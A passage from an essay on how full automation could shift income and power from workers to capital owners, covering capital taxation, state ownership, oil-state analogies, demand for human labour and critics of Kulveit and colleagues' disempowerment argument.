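Competition between AI companies would help, but not enough. Nordhaus's work suggests that most of the gains from a new technology reach buyers as lower prices, and cheap AI would let any income buy more. But even if AI companies make no unusual profits, the owners of the chips, power stations and factories still collect the return on them.

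Trammell thinks redistribution could become easier to justify. Governments now hesitate to tax high earners because they don't want to discourage hard work, but that concern would matter less if machines did the work. Voters also tend to think inherited income is less deserved than wages. Taxing capital would still slow growth, since owners would have less to reinvest and less reason to reinvest it. Taxing only what people spend wouldn't discourage saving, but it would raise little while owners reinvest most of their income.

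The bigger difficulty is that owners can invest elsewhere. Suppose an investor has equal amounts of capital in two countries, and one raises its taxes, so he puts all his new investment in the other. If he earns 5% a year, it takes nearly a decade before the lower-tax country has twice as much of his capital as the first. If he earns 100%, it takes less than a year. Robot factories could also go almost anywhere, since they wouldn't need local workers. Trammell therefore wants countries to tax capital together, but a country that attracts enough of it could outgrow the others and ignore their threats.

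Land can't move, but Trammell estimates natural resources account for only about 5% of the world's income, so taxing them wouldn't replace most wages. He also suggests making rich individuals spend a minimum share of their wealth, as foundations must. Requiring the patient investor to spend half his income, as the other investor does, would stop him from pulling ahead, but it wouldn't help people who own no machines.

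In one of his more radical alternatives, the state owns all the capital, AI-run firms compete with one another, and people receive cash to spend as they like. Hayek's objection to central planning would be much weaker here, because each firm would still respond to prices and local facts. Consumers would direct production without earning wages or owning capital, but they would depend on the government to keep paying them.

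Governments might have less reason to support people whose wages fall. Kulveit and colleagues argue that states extended education and political rights partly because they needed skilled workers, taxpayers and soldiers. Countries that live on oil are a rough test of what happens when a state needs its citizens less. Kuwait and Qatar support their citizens generously but give them limited political power. In Equatorial Guinea, the ruling family grew rich while most people stayed poor. Norway saved much of its oil money for the public, but it was already a stable democracy when it found the oil. These cases suggest that transfers can last without wages to tax, and that having strong institutions beforehand helps a lot.

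Trammell also suggests that people might keep some power because they could do so much damage, for example with engineered viruses. Kulveit replied that such weapons endanger people more than they endanger a state run by machines, and that a state threatened this way would have a reason to want fewer people around. He is probably right that such a threat would be an unreliable way for people to secure continued financial support.

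### Work that people want people to do

Some customers may go on paying for human musicians, nurses or priests when machines could do the same work. Because those workers spend their wages, some of the money goes to other workers, and each round delays its arrival with owners who save most of what they get. If firms buy no human work themselves, then:

people's consumption = output × s / (1 − h × (1 − s))

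Here s is the share of their income that owners spend, and h is the share of all consumption spent on human work. In the example, s is 0.2 and output is 1,000. With wages of 100 and total consumption of 280, people spend about 36% of their consumption on one another's work. If they spent half, consumption would rise to 333. If they spent 90%, it would reach 714, and people would again consume about 70% of output.

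A preference for human work could protect people's share of the economy, but it would have to be very strong. Trammell notes that buyers have to shift their spending towards human work as machine-made goods become plentiful, so it isn't enough for a few jobs to stay human. Buyers won't make that shift if they find the machine version nearly as good. The early signs are mixed. People still pay to watch human athletes, but Kulveit and colleagues point out that some already turn to AI for friendship and romance, which might have seemed the safest human roles.

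Such jobs would also leave workers dependent on owners' tastes. If a few families owned the machines, a musician might earn a good living playing at their parties, but those families would decide what kind of music most musicians played.

### Whether markets ever served people well

Some critics of Kulveit and colleagues doubt their premise that economies and governments satisfy people's wants fairly well. Cowen asks when humans were ever in control. thezvi shares Kulveit and colleagues' fear about AI but thinks these systems often serve people terribly, and that they last because even that has been good enough.

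Slavery supports the critics' case more strongly than hidden fees and addictive products do. Cotton planters in the American South depended completely on enslaved people's work but did not serve them, because those people couldn't leave and had little or no money to spend. Being needed helps workers only if they can withhold their work or take it elsewhere. Kulveit and colleagues may therefore give too much credit to firms' need for labour and too little to the laws and political struggles that gave workers the right to leave.

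That weakens their account of the past more than their warning about the future. As thezvi observes, even dictators have had to keep enough people alive and productive to run their farms and armies. Full automation would remove that need, which would matter most to people with neither property nor an effective vote.
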